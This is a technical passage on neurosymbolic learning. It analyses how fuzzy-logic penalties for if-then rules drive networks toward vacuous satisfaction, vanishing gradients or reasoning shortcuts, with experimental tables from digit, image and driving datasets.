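The network computes each output from a score, which can be any number. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) maps this score to an output between 0 and 1. At an output *a*, the function's slope is a(1 − a). The slope is 0.25 when the output is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when the output is 0.001, so outputs near 0 or 1 hardly respond to a change in their score. Classifiers with several classes use the softmax function, which has the same slope for a class's output with respect to that class's own score.

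Multiplying by these slopes, we find that the product penalty pulls on the antecedent's score with strength a(1 − a)(1 − c) and on the consequent's score with strength ac(1 − c). The ratio between them is

(1 − a) / c.

The two are equal when a + c = 1, so the boundary has not moved. Away from it, the imbalance can be much greater than before.

This matters most for a class without labels, whose *c* starts near 0 because the labelled images push its score down. Suppose a network gives "nine" 0.7 for an upside-down six and "six" 0.001 for the upright one. If the outputs were free variables, they would receive fairly even pulls of 0.999 and 0.7, and would end at 0 and 0.29. But the pull on the antecedent's score is 300 times the pull on the consequent's. If we follow the scores instead of the outputs (the constant quantity is now x + e^x + y − e^(−y), for scores x and y), *c* has risen only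 from 0.001 to 0.00101 by the time *a* has fallen from 0.7 to 0.01. The rule then has almost no further effect on training, and the network has learned nothing about sixes. This fits the digit experiments, in which the semantic loss removed the correct antecedents and taught no sixes.

The effect is weaker when *c* starts higher. In the driving example, where the antecedent starts at 0.8 and the consequent at 0.1, the consequent would reach about 0.47 by the time the antecedent fell to 0.01. Neither score ever stops changing, but *c* would then rise too slowly to matter in practice.

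The Łukasiewicz implication also has unequal gradients on the scores. With the same 0.7 and 0.001, its gradients are equal in size on the outputs but become 0.21 and 0.001 on the scores. Takemura and Inoue's matrix method, which did recognise most of the missing digits, uses minus the logarithm of this implication. Its equal treatment of the two outputs therefore explains its success less well than it first appears to, unless the rule took effect before the labelled images had made the score for "six" very low.

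For Gödel and Goguen, a logarithm does help. Goguen's penalty becomes −log(c/a), or log a − log c. Its pull on the consequent's score is 1 − c, which is 0.999 in the example, compared with 0.3 for the antecedent. Goguen and Gödel still do worst in the experiments that compare implications on ordinary data, even though these gradients make Goguen with a logarithm look like the best penalty for teaching the missing sixes.

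### Most objects are not ravens

When a network violates an if-then rule, it is usually wrong about the antecedent and right about the consequent, the reverse of what we have assumed so far. Suppose the rule is "all ravens are black" and the network reports a raven that is not black. Van Krieken and colleagues list four possible responses. We can trust "raven" and conclude that the object is black, or trust "not black" and conclude that it is not a raven. We can distrust both observations and conclude that it is a black object that is not a raven. Finally, the object may be a real exception, such as a white raven. We can't tell which response is correct from the network's two outputs alone. But the world contains far more things that are neither black nor ravens than ravens, so without other information, the best guess is that the object is not a raven.

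The argument is named after the raven paradox, a puzzle about evidence that the philosopher Carl Hempel described in 1945. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". If an observation that fits a statement supports it, and also supports every equivalent statement, then a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. Most people find this absurd. Penalties similarly fail to distinguish black ravens from green apples. Suppose one network has reported a thousand black ravens and one white raven, and another has reported a thousand green apples and one white raven. The rule has the same truth value for both networks, although only the first has reported many ravens.

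Exceptions show the limits of both corrections. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) illustrates this with a short story on its cover. A network finds a white raven, and its supervisors, who know that ravens are black, tell it that the bird is not a raven. Millions of steps later, the loss has halved and the network reports a flight of black ravens. The supervisors are satisfied, despite "something off about the raven on the top left".

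The product penalty mostly lowers antecedents, which should usually be correct if most antecedents are false. This defence can be tested on a dataset with hidden labels by counting how often each half of the gradient points in the correct direction.

### The "same" experiment

van Krieken and colleagues made that count on MNIST. They kept the labels of 1% of the digits and treated the other 99% as unlabelled. Besides recognising digits, the network had to say whether two images show the same digit. Three kinds of rule connected these tasks:

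1. If x is a zero and y is a zero, then x and y are the same (and likewise for the other nine digits).
2. If x is a zero and x and y are the same, then y is a zero (likewise for the others).
3. If x and y are the same, then y and x are the same.

They measured what share of the total gradient went to consequents, and how much of the gradient on each half of the rule was correct. The gradient was correct when it raised a consequent that was true or lowered an antecedent that was false.

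A network trained on the labelled digits alone reached an accuracy of 95.18%. Adding the rules with product operators throughout, including the Reichenbach implication, raised accuracy to 96.5%. Only 8% of the gradient went to consequents, and 99% of the gradient on antecedents was correct. Replacing Reichenbach with the Goguen implication lowered accuracy to 94.8%, slightly below the network without rules. Consequents then received 62% of the gradient, but only 4% of that was correct, because the logarithm in the loss makes Goguen push hardest on the consequents to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and most of those are false.

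The 99% score on antecedents shows only that antecedents are rarely true. Two random digits are both zeros about one time in a hundred, so lowering the antecedent of the first rule at random would be correct about 99% of the time. For consequents, random choice would be correct about 10% of the time. The product operators reached 72% on consequents, which is evidence that the network used the rules to find correct labels, while Goguen's 4% was worse than chance.

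van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, compared the implications more directly by keeping every other operator fixed. In these runs the network without rules reached 95.0%.

| Implication | Accuracy (%) | Gradient on consequents (%) | Correct on consequents (%) | Correct on antecedents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 96.9 | 8 | 85 | 99 |
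| Łukasiewicz | 97.0 | 50 | 3 | 97 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 96.1 | 10 | 88 | 97 |
| Gödel | 90.6 | 100 | 7 | none |
| Goguen | 94.0 | 86 | 1 | 97 |

The ranking nearly reverses that of the driving example. The two implications that kept the pedestrian there are the only ones that made the network worse than it was without rules. But wrong consequent updates did not always ruin training in the table. Łukasiewicz had the highest accuracy of the five, even though half of its gradient went to consequents and 97% of that half was wrong. The useful updates must have come from the half that went to antecedents.

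Results for single rules support the same conclusion. Van Krieken and colleagues obtained 95.6% accuracy with only the first kind of rule and 95.2% with only the second. The digits appear in the consequent of the second kind but only in the antecedent of the first, so the first can give the network only negative examples of each digit. The differences are small, but they suggest that lowering antecedents can teach a network something and is not always an evasion.

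### Many correct updates and one lost class

The raven argument justifies the average update, but it is less reassuring about the few images that do show ravens, because the same parameters produce the outputs for all images. *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) gives a small example of the problem. The data had four clusters of points, each with its own colour and shape, so all blue points were circles and all circles were blue. Only the shapes were labelled in the training data. The only rule was "if a point is blue, it is a circle", and the loss used the Reichenbach implication. The network predicted the colours correctly at first, but after training it no longer predicted blue for any point. When the rule was reversed to "if a point is a circle, it is blue", the network even got shapes wrong, although those were labelled.

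He and colleagues call this tendency implication bias and trace it to the points for which the rule is irrelevant. Consider an object with *a* = 0.02 and *c* = 0, which the network already classifies as neither a raven nor black. Its penalty is only 0.02, but the downward pull on *a* is 1, the largest possible. A clear violation with *a* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1 has a penalty of 0.81 but a pull of only 0.9. After the sigmoid, the violation has the larger pull on the antecedent's score, about 0.08 compared with 0.02 for the irrelevant object. Still, five such irrelevant objects together outweigh one violation, and a dataset with many classes may contain dozens of them for every violation.

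Each of these updates is correct for its own object, but together they can teach the network to classify nothing as a raven, which is the right answer for nearly every object. This can happen even when 99% of antecedent updates are correct. The "same" experiment avoided it, probably because every digit had labelled examples that kept its score up. He et al. also expect the bias to do little harm when the rules are complete and there are enough labels.

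### Changing how much each example counts

One remedy is to reduce the influence of examples that already nearly satisfy the rule. He et al. do this by squaring each example's loss, dropping all losses below a threshold, or squaring only the small losses. Squaring multiplies an example's gradient by twice its loss. For the two objects above, this factor is 0.04 for the irrelevant one and 1.62 for the violation.

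He and colleagues tested the method on sums made of CIFAR-10 images. Each of the ten classes stands for a digit, four images form an equation such as 1 + 5 = 06, and a hundred rules state the correct sums. With between one and eight labelled images per class, the ordinary fuzzy loss reached an accuracy of about 19%, the semantic loss 68% to 73%, and the version with a threshold about 85%. For any one of these rules, the fuzzy and semantic losses move a single prediction along the same curve, so the gap between them probably comes from how strongly each weights one example against another. However, the researchers also chose the overall weights of the two losses separately, which may contribute to the gap.

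The gain did not carry over to rules that contain less information. In another test, the rules stated only which broader group each of a hundred classes belongs to, for instance that every shark is a fish. With ten labels per class, accuracy was 45.2% without rules and 45.6% with the rules and the threshold. He and colleagues also tried replacing "if" with "if and only if", a standard device in logic programming. This worked less well the more rules they removed, because "only if" is false when the rules leave out some of the valid reasons.

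Sigmoidal implications, which van Krieken and colleagues introduced, apply a similar idea inside the implication. They take the truth value I of an existing implication and pass it through an S-shaped curve:

new truth value = [(1 + e^(s/2)) × σ(s(I − ½)) − 1] / (e^(s/2) − 1),

where σ is the sigmoid function and s sets how steep the curve is. The remaining terms make sure that 0 stays 0 and 1 stays 1. With s close to 0 the curve is almost a straight line and nothing changes. With s = 9, the gradient shrinks to about a tenth wherever the rule is almost completely true or almost completely false, and grows to 2.3 times its size where I is one half. The pull on the antecedent of an irrelevant object, with *a* and *c* both near 0, drops from 1 to 0.1.

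With plain gradient descent, s = 9 gave the highest accuracy in the "same" experiment, 97.3% compared with 96.9% for the ordinary Reichenbach implication. With Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter, both reached 96.3%. As s increased, a larger share of the gradient went to consequents, and the updates to both halves became less accurate. The most accurate setting therefore did not have the most correct updates. Van Krieken and colleagues suggest that updates near the corners are usually correct but uninformative, because they reinforce what the network already predicts.

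None of these remedies moves the boundary at a + c = 1. They are all increasing functions of the original penalty, so training still pushes the antecedent toward false for a raven that starts on the wrong side of the boundary, unless something else intervenes. He and colleagues show that the sigmoidal version remains biased by their definition. But the remedies can stop large numbers of non-ravens from pulling the real ravens across the boundary.

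### Blocking the gradient to the antecedent

A more drastic remedy is to treat *a* as a constant when calculating the gradient, which most machine learning software can do with one instruction. Training can then satisfy the rule only by raising the consequent, so the rule no longer pushes the network toward the vacuous solution.

It also removes the main way of correcting a wrong antecedent. With *a* fixed, a(1 − c) reaches zero only when *c* is 1, unless *a* is exactly 0. An object with *a* = 0.1 and *c* = 0 would therefore still move to "black", just more slowly than an obvious raven. The Gödel implication is milder because it stops raising *c* once *c* reaches *a*. Comparing it with Łukasiewicz isolates the effect of changing the antecedent, since both have the same gradient for the consequent but only Łukasiewicz changes the antecedent. In the "same" experiment, Gödel reached 90.6% accuracy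 and Łukasiewicz 97.0%.

van Krieken and colleagues had tried intermediate settings in their 2019 experiment. The task was to name the objects in photographs from PASCAL-PART, a dataset that also records which objects are parts of others. Seven pictures had labels and 2,128 did not, and the rules described parts and wholes. With the ordinary product penalty, the gradient on antecedents was about 100 times as large as the gradient on consequents. They then rescaled the two so that consequents received a fixed share, and averaged the results over 20 random choices of the labelled pictures.

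| Training | Precision on object types |
|---|---|
| No rules | 0.440 |
| Rules, no rescaling | 0.455 |
| Consequents receive 0% | 0.454 |
| Consequents receive 10% | 0.505 |
| Consequents receive 25% | 0.517 |
| Consequents receive 50% | 0.510 |
| Consequents receive 75% | 0.496 |
| Consequents receive 100% | 0.435 |

Blocking the antecedent completely was slightly worse than having no rules. Blocking the consequent completely was about as good as the ordinary penalty, which had hardly used the consequent anyway. Most of the benefit came from giving each half a substantial share, and anything from 10% to 75% worked better than either extreme. (The rescaling also alters the overall size of the gradient, so the last row is not quite the same as deleting one half of the ordinary penalty.)

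At many points in training, about half of the gradient on consequents raised a true consequent, but did so because the network wrongly predicted that the antecedent was true. These errors seem to have helped.

Blocking is easier to justify when the antecedent has labels and the consequent has none, as with the missing sixes, because the network can then learn the antecedent without the rule's help. van Krieken and colleagues did not test blocking on a class deliberately left unlabelled, but it would probably not be enough by itself. With *a* held at 0.7 and *c* at 0.001, the product penalty's gradient on the score for "six" has a magnitude of only 0.0007, which the gradients from the labelled images could easily outweigh. An engineer could replace the penalty with −a log c, which raises the magnitude to about 0.7. But this uses the network's own prediction for the upside-down image as a label,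 so every image that it mistakes for an upside-down nine would be wrongly labelled as a six.

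## When do fuzzy logic operators give no useful gradient?

Most rules are longer than "if P then Q". The "if" part often joins several conditions with "and", the "then" part may offer alternatives with "or", and the whole rule is supposed to hold for all examples. The engineer also needs formulas for "and", "or" and "all". Some of the standard formulas have a gradient of exactly zero for most of the outputs that a half-trained network produces, and the rule then has no effect on training.

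### Three versions of "and" and "or"

A t-norm is a function T that extends "and" to truth values between 0 and 1. The order and grouping of its inputs must not matter, the result must never fall when an input rises, and T(a, 1) must equal a. It follows that all t-norms agree with ordinary logic when the inputs are 0 or 1, as the survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes, but between these values they differ. The matching "or" comes from the equivalence of "a or b" with "not (not a and not b)", which gives 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b). These are the three most common pairs, with their derivatives with respect to a:

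| Logic | a and b | Derivative of "and" | a or b | Derivative of "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 1 if a < b, 0 if a > b | max(a, b) | 1 if a > b, 0 if a < b |
| Product | ab | b | a + b − ab | 1 − b |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 1 if a + b > 1, 0 if a + b < 1 | min(a + b, 1) | 1 if a + b < 1, 0 if a + b > 1 |

If a and b are the probabilities of two independent statements, their product is the chance that both are true. If we don't know how the statements are related, that chance can be anywhere from the Łukasiewicz value to the Gödel value. For a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, the Łukasiewicz value is 0.3, the product is 0.42 and the Gödel value is 0.6.

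Van Krieken and colleagues distinguish two defects. A derivative is vanishing if it is zero over a whole interval, not just at isolated points. The Łukasiewicz "and" has this defect on half of its possible inputs. An operator is single-passing if at most one of its inputs has a non-zero derivative at a time, as with the minimum and the maximum. Any combination of single-passing operators is also single-passing, so a rule with a thousand conditions, written entirely with minimum and maximum, corrects one output per step, although the program has to calculate all of them.

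The product has neither defect, but its derivative with respect to a is b. The derivative is therefore only 0.1 when both inputs are 0.1, where the "and" is clearly false and needs a large correction, but 0.9 when both are 0.9, where it needs little. Van Krieken and colleagues do not consider this a sensible way to learn.

### Two small formulas from random starts

To see what these defects do, van Krieken and colleagues started from random truth values for three statements and used gradient ascent to search for values that make a formula fully true.

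With the Gödel operators, gradient search satisfied "(a or b) and (not a or c)" from 88.8% of the starting points. One failure starts at a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The first bracket has the lower value, so the gradient raises a. Once a passes 0.5, the second bracket has the lower value, so the gradient lowers a again. The search oscillates around a = 0.5 forever, and b and c never receive any gradient, although raising either one could have resolved the conflict.

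In one experiment, a gradient-based search using the Łukasiewicz operators on "(a and b) or (c and not a)" succeeded from about 83.5% of the starts. The first bracket is zero if a + b is at most 1, and the second is zero if c is at most a. If both are zero, the gradient is generally zero too, so the search can't move. For uniformly random values, this happens with probability ∫₀¹ a(1 − a) da = 1/6, which predicts a success rate of 83.3%. Practically all of the failures are therefore starts at which the gradient was already zero.

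The first formula means "if a then c, otherwise b", and the second means "if a then b, otherwise c". They are the same rule with b and c swapped. Yet with the Gödel operators, the search fails from about one in nine starting points on the first formula and always succeeds on the second. Someone writing the rule would normally treat the choice between the two forms as a matter of taste.

### "For all" as a very long "and"

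"For all" is an "and" with one input per case, so we can extend each t-norm to n cases. The minimum takes the lowest truth value and the product multiplies all of them. The Łukasiewicz version is

max(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1), 0).

A case with truth value x falls short of full truth by 1 − x. When these shortfalls add up to 1 or more, both the result and its gradient are zero. With 64 cases, the average truth value must exceed 63/64, about 98.4%, before the rule has any effect on training. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that, for n cases, only 1/n! of all possible inputs have a non-zero gradient.

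Two other t-norms have a non-zero gradient on somewhat more of the input space. The nilpotent minimum equals the ordinary minimum if the two lowest values add up to more than 1, and is zero otherwise, so its gradient is non-zero on 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the space for n inputs. The Yager family moves from Łukasiewicz at p = 1 towards the minimum as its parameter p grows. At p = 2, the gradient is non-zero when the squared distances of the inputs from 1 add up to less than 1.

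| Number of cases | Łukasiewicz | Nilpotent minimum | Yager, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| 5 | 0.83% | 6.25% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.00003% | 0.2% | 0.25% |

These shares assume that all truth values are equally likely. A network that already obeys the rule almost everywhere will do better, but it needs the rule least. In the digit experiments of van Krieken and colleagues, the nilpotent minimum had a zero gradient throughout training, and the network reached the same 95.2% accuracy as one trained without rules.

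A gradient that is usually zero can be worse than no gradient at all. When van Krieken and colleagues changed only the formula for "for all" and gave the rules ten times the weight, accuracy with the Łukasiewicz version fell to 78.2%. Its gradient is rarely nonzero, but when it is, the derivative is 1 for every case at once. The network then receives a very large update, which probably explains the drop in accuracy.

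The product fails for a more mundane reason. A thousand cases with a truth value of 0.9 multiply to about 10⁻⁴⁶, which the usual 32-bit number format rounds to zero. The remedy is to take the logarithm, which has its maximum in the same place:

log(x₁ × … × xₙ) = log x₁ + … + log xₙ.

The derivative for each case is now 1/x, whatever the other cases are. A case at 0.9 gets a derivative of about 1.1 and a case at 0.1 gets 10, so the worst violations receive the largest corrections. With a minus sign in front, the sum is cross-entropy, the standard loss for a classifier, with "the rule holds here" as the label for every case. Cross-entropy adds up −log of the probability that the network gives to each correct label. Ordinary training on labelled data therefore already uses a "for all" rule, which is that every labelled image has its label.

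*T-Norms Driven Loss Functions for Machine Learning* (2019) generalizes this. Many t-norms have a generator, a decreasing function g with g(1) = 0, and summing g(x) over the cases gives a penalty. For the product, g(x) is −log x. For Łukasiewicz, it is 1 − x, so the penalty is the sum of the shortfalls, and its gradient is never zero. The penalty does not need the cut-off, which only kept the result between 0 and 1.

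With the log-product as "for all", the network of van Krieken and colleagues reached 96.3%, the highest of the ten versions they compared. With the minimum, it reached 86.6%. But the log-product's gradient divides by the truth value of each case, which also magnifies real exceptions. If the network correctly reports a white raven and the rule's truth value there is 0.01, the derivative is 100. The minimum gives the entire gradient to the single worst case, which may be a raven painted red.

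### Ten conditions at 0.8

The logarithm works only when "for all" is the outermost part of the rule, because "if-then" takes truth values as input and the logarithm's result is no longer one. It therefore can't be used on a long "and" inside an antecedent.

Suppose a rule has ten conditions, and the network gives each of them 0.8 and the consequent 0.1. If we read outputs above one half as "yes", all ten conditions hold but the consequent does not, so the network has broken the rule. The next table shows the rule translated as "not P, or Q" in each logic.

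| Logic | Antecedent | Whole rule | Downward pull on each condition | Upward pull on the consequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 on one condition, 0 on the other nine | 0 |
| Product | 0.107 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under Łukasiewicz logic, the rule counts as fully satisfied and has no effect on training. It is vacuously satisfied before training begins, because the arithmetic makes the antecedent false even though the network classifies every condition as true. Five conditions at 0.8 would be enough to cause this.

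The product has a gradient, but the ten conditions together receive about eleven times as much of it as the consequent. The gradient also fades quickly as the conditions fall. When each is at 0.5, the antecedent is below 0.001 and the consequent receives almost no gradient.

In *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators*, Yang, Lee and Park (2022) avoid the fading by rounding each output to 1 if it is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, then checking the rule on the rounded values. Rounding leaves no useful gradient, so they compute the gradient as if the derivative of the rounding were 1. In the example, the rule now correctly counts as completely broken.

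However, a gradient that never vanishes does not protect against the vacuous solution. Their formula gives every part of a violated clause a gradient of the same size, so unless labels fix the conditions, all ten fall as fast as the consequent rises. The conditions are 0.3 from the threshold and the consequent is 0.4 from it, so if the outputs could move freely, the conditions would cross it first and the rule would be satisfied vacuously. Another term in the loss makes the network more confident in its predictions wherever a clause already holds, and that term would then push both the conditions and the consequent further down.

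### When the arithmetic changes what the rule means

Yang and colleagues mention a further cost of fuzzy logic, which is that the translation can alter logical properties of the rules, such as whether anything satisfies them. "Exactly one of a and b" is a good example. We can write it as "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", or as "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". In ordinary logic the two are equivalent. For a network that is completely undecided, with a = b = 0.5, they have these truth values:

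| Logic | (a or b) and (not a or not b) | (a and not b) or (b and not a) |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 0 |

With the Łukasiewicz operators, the first form is fully true whenever a + b = 1. The two outputs of a two-class classifier always add up to 1 if they are probabilities, so this penalty can never give the network a useful gradient. The second form equals the absolute difference between a and b, so it is completely false when the network is undecided and both outputs are 0.5.

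The product values are wrong because a and b each occur twice in the formula, and multiplication treats the two occurrences as independent statements. If every statement occurs once, as in the pedestrian rule, the product gives the correct probability for independent outputs. The semantic loss uses the correct value of 0.5 for both forms.

Repeating a condition can also lower its truth value. The product turns "a and a" into a², and Łukasiewicz lowers it further, to max(2a − 1, 0), which is 0 at a = 0.5. If an engineer lists one condition twice under two names, the antecedent becomes harder to satisfy and the rule becomes easier to satisfy vacuously. "Or" has the opposite problem. If a network gives each of ten images a probability of 0.1 of being a nine, the Łukasiewicz "or" makes "at least one of these is a nine" fully true.

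A statement with no content can also have a gradient. *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (2021) measures how well different translations preserve tautologies, which are formulas that are always true. With the product "or", "if A then A" becomes 1 − a + a², which is only 0.75 at a = 0.5. Training on it would push a away from 0.5 towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer. The paper finds that Łukasiewicz logic and product logic with the Goguen implication preserve tautologies best, but their gradients vanish over large regions.

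### No "and" has every desirable property

There are limits to how much a better formula for "and" can help. In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) wanted "and" to have a property they call shadow-lifting, which means that when all parts are equally true, raising any one of them raises the whole. Training then rewards partial progress. They showed that no formula with this property can be both associative (grouping does not matter) and idempotent ("a and a" equals a), as "and" is in ordinary logic.

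The conflict is easy to prove if we require that raising a part always raises the whole. Let A(x, y) be any formula for "and". By the two laws,

A(x, A(x, y)) = A(A(x, x), y) = A(x, y).

Therefore, A(x, A(x, y)) = A(x, y). Raising the second input always raises the result, so two different second inputs can't give the same result when the first input is x, and A(x, y) must equal y. The first input then has no influence, which contradicts the requirement.

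Every logic therefore lacks some desirable property. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) shows which laws hold in each system. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) checked many of these properties with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a proof. None of the logics they examined has all the properties they consider desirable. The theorem does not apply to the semantic loss, because that loss evaluates the formula as a whole instead of combining the truth values of its parts.

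### Which operators do best in practice?

In July 2026, Takemura and Inoue compared the operators on digit addition, DeepProbLog's standard demonstration.

| Operators | Digits recognised (%) |
|---|---|
| Product | 91.7 |
| Product, calculated with logarithms | 90.5 |
| Matrix method | 88.5 |
| Łukasiewicz | 87.5 |
| Gödel | 82.9 |

Gödel's last place is expected, since the operator corrects only one input at a time. The product's first place is more surprising, because its gradient shrinks towards zero whenever one of the inputs does, whereas the Łukasiewicz gradient is 1 wherever it is not zero. Takemura and Inoue suggest that the task is too easy for this to matter, because the conjunctions are short and every example has an informative label. The cross-entropy loss probably also helps, because its logarithm divides the gradient by the product. If two digits each have a probability of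 0.1, the derivative of their product with respect to either one is 0.1, and dividing this by the product, 0.01, gives a gradient of magnitude 10.

The small differences in the table mean little, since the first two rows use mathematically the same function and still differ by 1.2 points. It is also odd that the network could learn at all with the Łukasiewicz "and", which has no gradient unless its two inputs sum to more than 1. An untrained network gives each digit a probability of only about 0.1. However, in the encoding that Takemura and Inoue print for a variant of the task, a single statement stands for a pair of digits, such as "the first is a 2 and the second is a 3". If they used the same encoding here, the "and" never had to combine the two digits, and the comparison provides little evidence about longer conjunctions.

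Van Krieken and colleagues obtained nearly the opposite ranking on a related task, with the rule that if two digits add up to nine, they are 0 and 9, or 1 and 8, and so on. When they changed only "and" and "or", Łukasiewicz reached 97.0%, the product 20.3% and Gödel 20.4%. But when they also used product operators for "for all", "there is" and "if-then", the result rose to 96.1%, while a full set of Łukasiewicz operators had no gradient during the whole run. *T-ILR* (2025) cites this work for the view that penalties work better with product logic, which is true of complete sets of matching operators. The best result, 97.7%, came from mixing a Yager "and", a log-product "for all" and a sigmoidal implication. Such a mixture no longer obeys the usual laws of logic, so equivalent formulas may diverge even more.

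The most extensive recent comparison is by Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*. Their own logic, QLL, works with losses that can be any number, where zero or less counts as satisfied. Its "and" is a smooth maximum of two losses,

(1/p) × log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ),

which gives up idempotence and keeps the other two properties. Its derivatives are never exactly zero, though they can come close. At p = 5, the value in their main experiments, a part whose loss is 3 lower than the other's has a derivative of about 0.0000003.

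In one of their tasks, a network had to recognise which faces of a die are visible in a picture, and the rule required it to predict exactly one of each pair of opposite faces. They wrote "exactly one" in the form that is fully true under Łukasiewicz logic when the network is undecided. After training, they tested the rule on slightly altered pictures. They used a gradient-based attack to search for an alteration that breaks the rule, and a verifier to try to prove that no such alteration exists. In the table, STL is Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic.

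| Logic | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting | Attack found no violation (%) | Rule proved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | | | | 25.6 | 6.2 |
| Gödel | yes | yes | no | 85.8 | 2.9 |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no | 92.2 | 5.9 |
| Product | no | yes | yes | 92.2 | 3.4 |
| Yager | no | yes | no | 91.2 | 3.4 |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes | 90.0 | 3.2 |
| STL | yes | no | yes | 41.8 | 10.6 |
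| QLL | no | yes | yes | 51.5 | 14.7 |

The table only weakly supports Flinkow and colleagues' conclusion that their experiments confirm the value of shadow-lifting. The product and DL2 both have this property, but the verifier proved the rule less often for networks trained with them than for the network trained without any rule. In a test with handwritten digits, the proved share was 46.0% for QLL but 0.0% for both STL and the product. QLL did best in both tests, but its standard deviation on the dice was 10.3 points over five runs, and Flinkow and colleagues say they cannot adequately explain its success.

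The gap between the last two columns is much larger than the differences between logics. For the Łukasiewicz network, the attack found no violation on 92.2% of the pictures. The verifier proved the rule for only 5.9% of those it examined, found a violation for 86% and ran out of time on the remaining 8.1%. Fuzzy penalties have no gradient once a rule counts as satisfied, so an attack that follows the gradient can't use it to find a nearby violation. Flinkow and colleagues make this point about training, which uses the same kind of search to find difficult examples, but it probably applies to the test too.

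## How can a network obey the rules while misreading what the symbols mean?

Even if the logical operators always supply a useful gradient and training brings the loss to zero, the network may have learned the wrong concepts, because a zero loss requires only that the concepts lead to the correct final label. Marconato and colleagues use the term "reasoning shortcut" for cases where a network predicts labels accurately and in agreement with the rules but grounds its concepts incorrectly.

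Write f for the concept extractor and β for the inference layer, so that β(f(x)) is the predicted label for an input x. Let f* be the extractor that the engineer wants. Training compares only labels, so the loss is zero whenever

β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) for every training input x.

A reasoning shortcut is an extractor that meets this condition even though f(x) differs from f*(x) for some inputs. Such shortcuts are possible whenever the rules assign the same label to more than one combination of concepts, as most rules do.

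Unlike in vacuous satisfaction, the "if" part of the rule can be true here and the network can derive the correct label from it, but the concepts in the rule refer to the wrong things. The vacuity check from hardware verification would not detect this, because replacing the "then" part with "false" would make the rule fail, as it does when nothing is wrong.

### Two sums and a wrong reading

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny version of the digit-addition task. The training data contain only two kinds of example: a 2 and a 3 with the label 5, and a 4 and a 5 with the label 9. The network reads each image separately, and the inference layer adds the two readings. This is one of the solutions that training can reach:

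| Digit in the image | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's reading | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Since 4 + 1 = 5 and 3 + 6 = 9, both predicted sums are correct. If the network assigns probability 1 to its readings, it also assigns probability 1 to each correct sum, and the loss is −log 1 = 0. More images of the same two pairs would not help, because the misreading fits them too.

The mistake appears only when the digits are paired in new ways. The network answers 7 instead of 6 for a 2 and a 4, and 4 instead of 7 for a 3 and a 4. It also gets the other two new pairs, 2 with 5 and 3 with 5, wrong. In every case, it correctly adds the values it has assigned to the digits.

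There are six ways to write 5 as an ordered sum of two digits and ten ways to write 9. No digit occurs in both training sums, so any reading of the first pair can be combined with any reading of the second, and 6 × 10 = 60 readings fit the data. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries like this one. When two groups of constraints have no concepts in common, the network can exchange concepts within one group without affecting the other.

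People already know what a 2 looks like, so they would never consider most of the 60 readings, but the loss has no term that rewards the intended reading over the others.

### Shortcuts with complete data

A network can misread the symbols even when no pairs are missing from the training data. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) give an example in which the training data contain all eight combinations of three bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones is odd. A network could read every odd input as 100 and every even input as 000. It would always give the correct label, but its concepts would carry almost no information about the individual bits. When they trained DeepProbLog on this task, it learned wrong concepts while predicting the labels perfectly.

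In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens by training three systems repeatedly until each had 30 runs with nearly optimal label predictions. On the three-bit task, all these runs had learned a shortcut. On digit addition with all 100 pairs of digits, the share was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the semantic loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks.

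In these runs the network received both digits together, so it could, for example, read a 3 and a 1 as a 1 and a 3. When it had to process each digit separately, no run learned a shortcut. This explains why DeepProbLog learns to read digits in its standard demonstration, where the same network reads each image separately and the training pairs cover all the sums.

### Pedestrians and red lights

BDD-OIA is a dataset of dashcam images labeled with the actions that are safe in each scene. In a simplified version of its rules, the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network outputs "red light" for either one and never outputs "pedestrian". An engineer then reuses its concept extractor in an ambulance, which in an emergency may pass red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

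| In the road | Network's concepts | Action under the everyday rule | Action under the emergency rule | Correct action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | go | go | go |
| Red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | go | stop |
| Both | red light | stop | go | stop |

The action is correct in all four rows under the everyday rule, so no amount of everyday driving data would reveal the confusion. Under the emergency rule, the ambulance drives at pedestrians, even though the rule contains no mistake and the ambulance applies it correctly to its own concepts.

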